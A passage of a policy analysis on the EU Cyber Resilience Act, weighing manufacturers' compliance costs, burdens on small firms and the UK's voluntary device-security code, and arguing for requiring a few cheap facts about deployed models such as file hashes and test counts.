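Manufacturers object mainly to the cost of compliance. In *Developing guidelines for the Cyber Resilience Act*, the industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2024) asked for rules on substantial modification that would not require extensive legal analysis for each update. It also asked that security updates alone not count as substantial modifications by default. The Commission largely agreed on security updates, but manufacturers still have to judge updates case by case. This could be a particular burden for models that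 need frequent retraining.

In its 2022 impact assessment, the Commission estimated total compliance costs of up to €29 billion, or about 2% of the market's €1,485 billion turnover. It expected the regulation to save businesses €180 billion to €290 billion a year in losses from security incidents. These were forecasts by the institution proposing the law, and they didn't include a separate cost for records about models.

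Small companies have the strongest case for leniency because many of the costs are fixed. If testing and documentation cost €50,000 a year, that adds €0.50 per router for a brand that sells 100,000 a year and €10 for one that sells 5,000. The European Union makes some allowance for this by exempting small companies from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline, and it plans a simplified documentation form. But according to cyberresilienceact.eu, work by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, found that small firms were more aware of the regulation than able to comply with it.

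Supporters of mandatory rules can point to the UK's experience. In 2018 the government published a voluntary code that asked makers of consumer devices to provide a public contact for reporting flaws. By 2021, surveys by the IoT Security Foundation found that only about one manufacturer in five had a policy for handling such reports. A contact page costs very little, so expense probably doesn't explain the low uptake.

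Voluntary records of models are patchy too, as Erfan and colleagues found on Hugging Face, though that is weaker evidence about device makers.

The UK figures are a good reason to require a few facts that are inexpensive to provide, such as the deployed file's hash, the parent model's hash and the test counts. They don't show that a longer mandatory list would be worth the expense, or that the entries would be true. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to keep an SBOM but not to show it to customers, so buyers won't get even these facts from it. The regulation does allow customers to set stricter requirements for what they buy, so large buyers can ask for these facts in their contracts.
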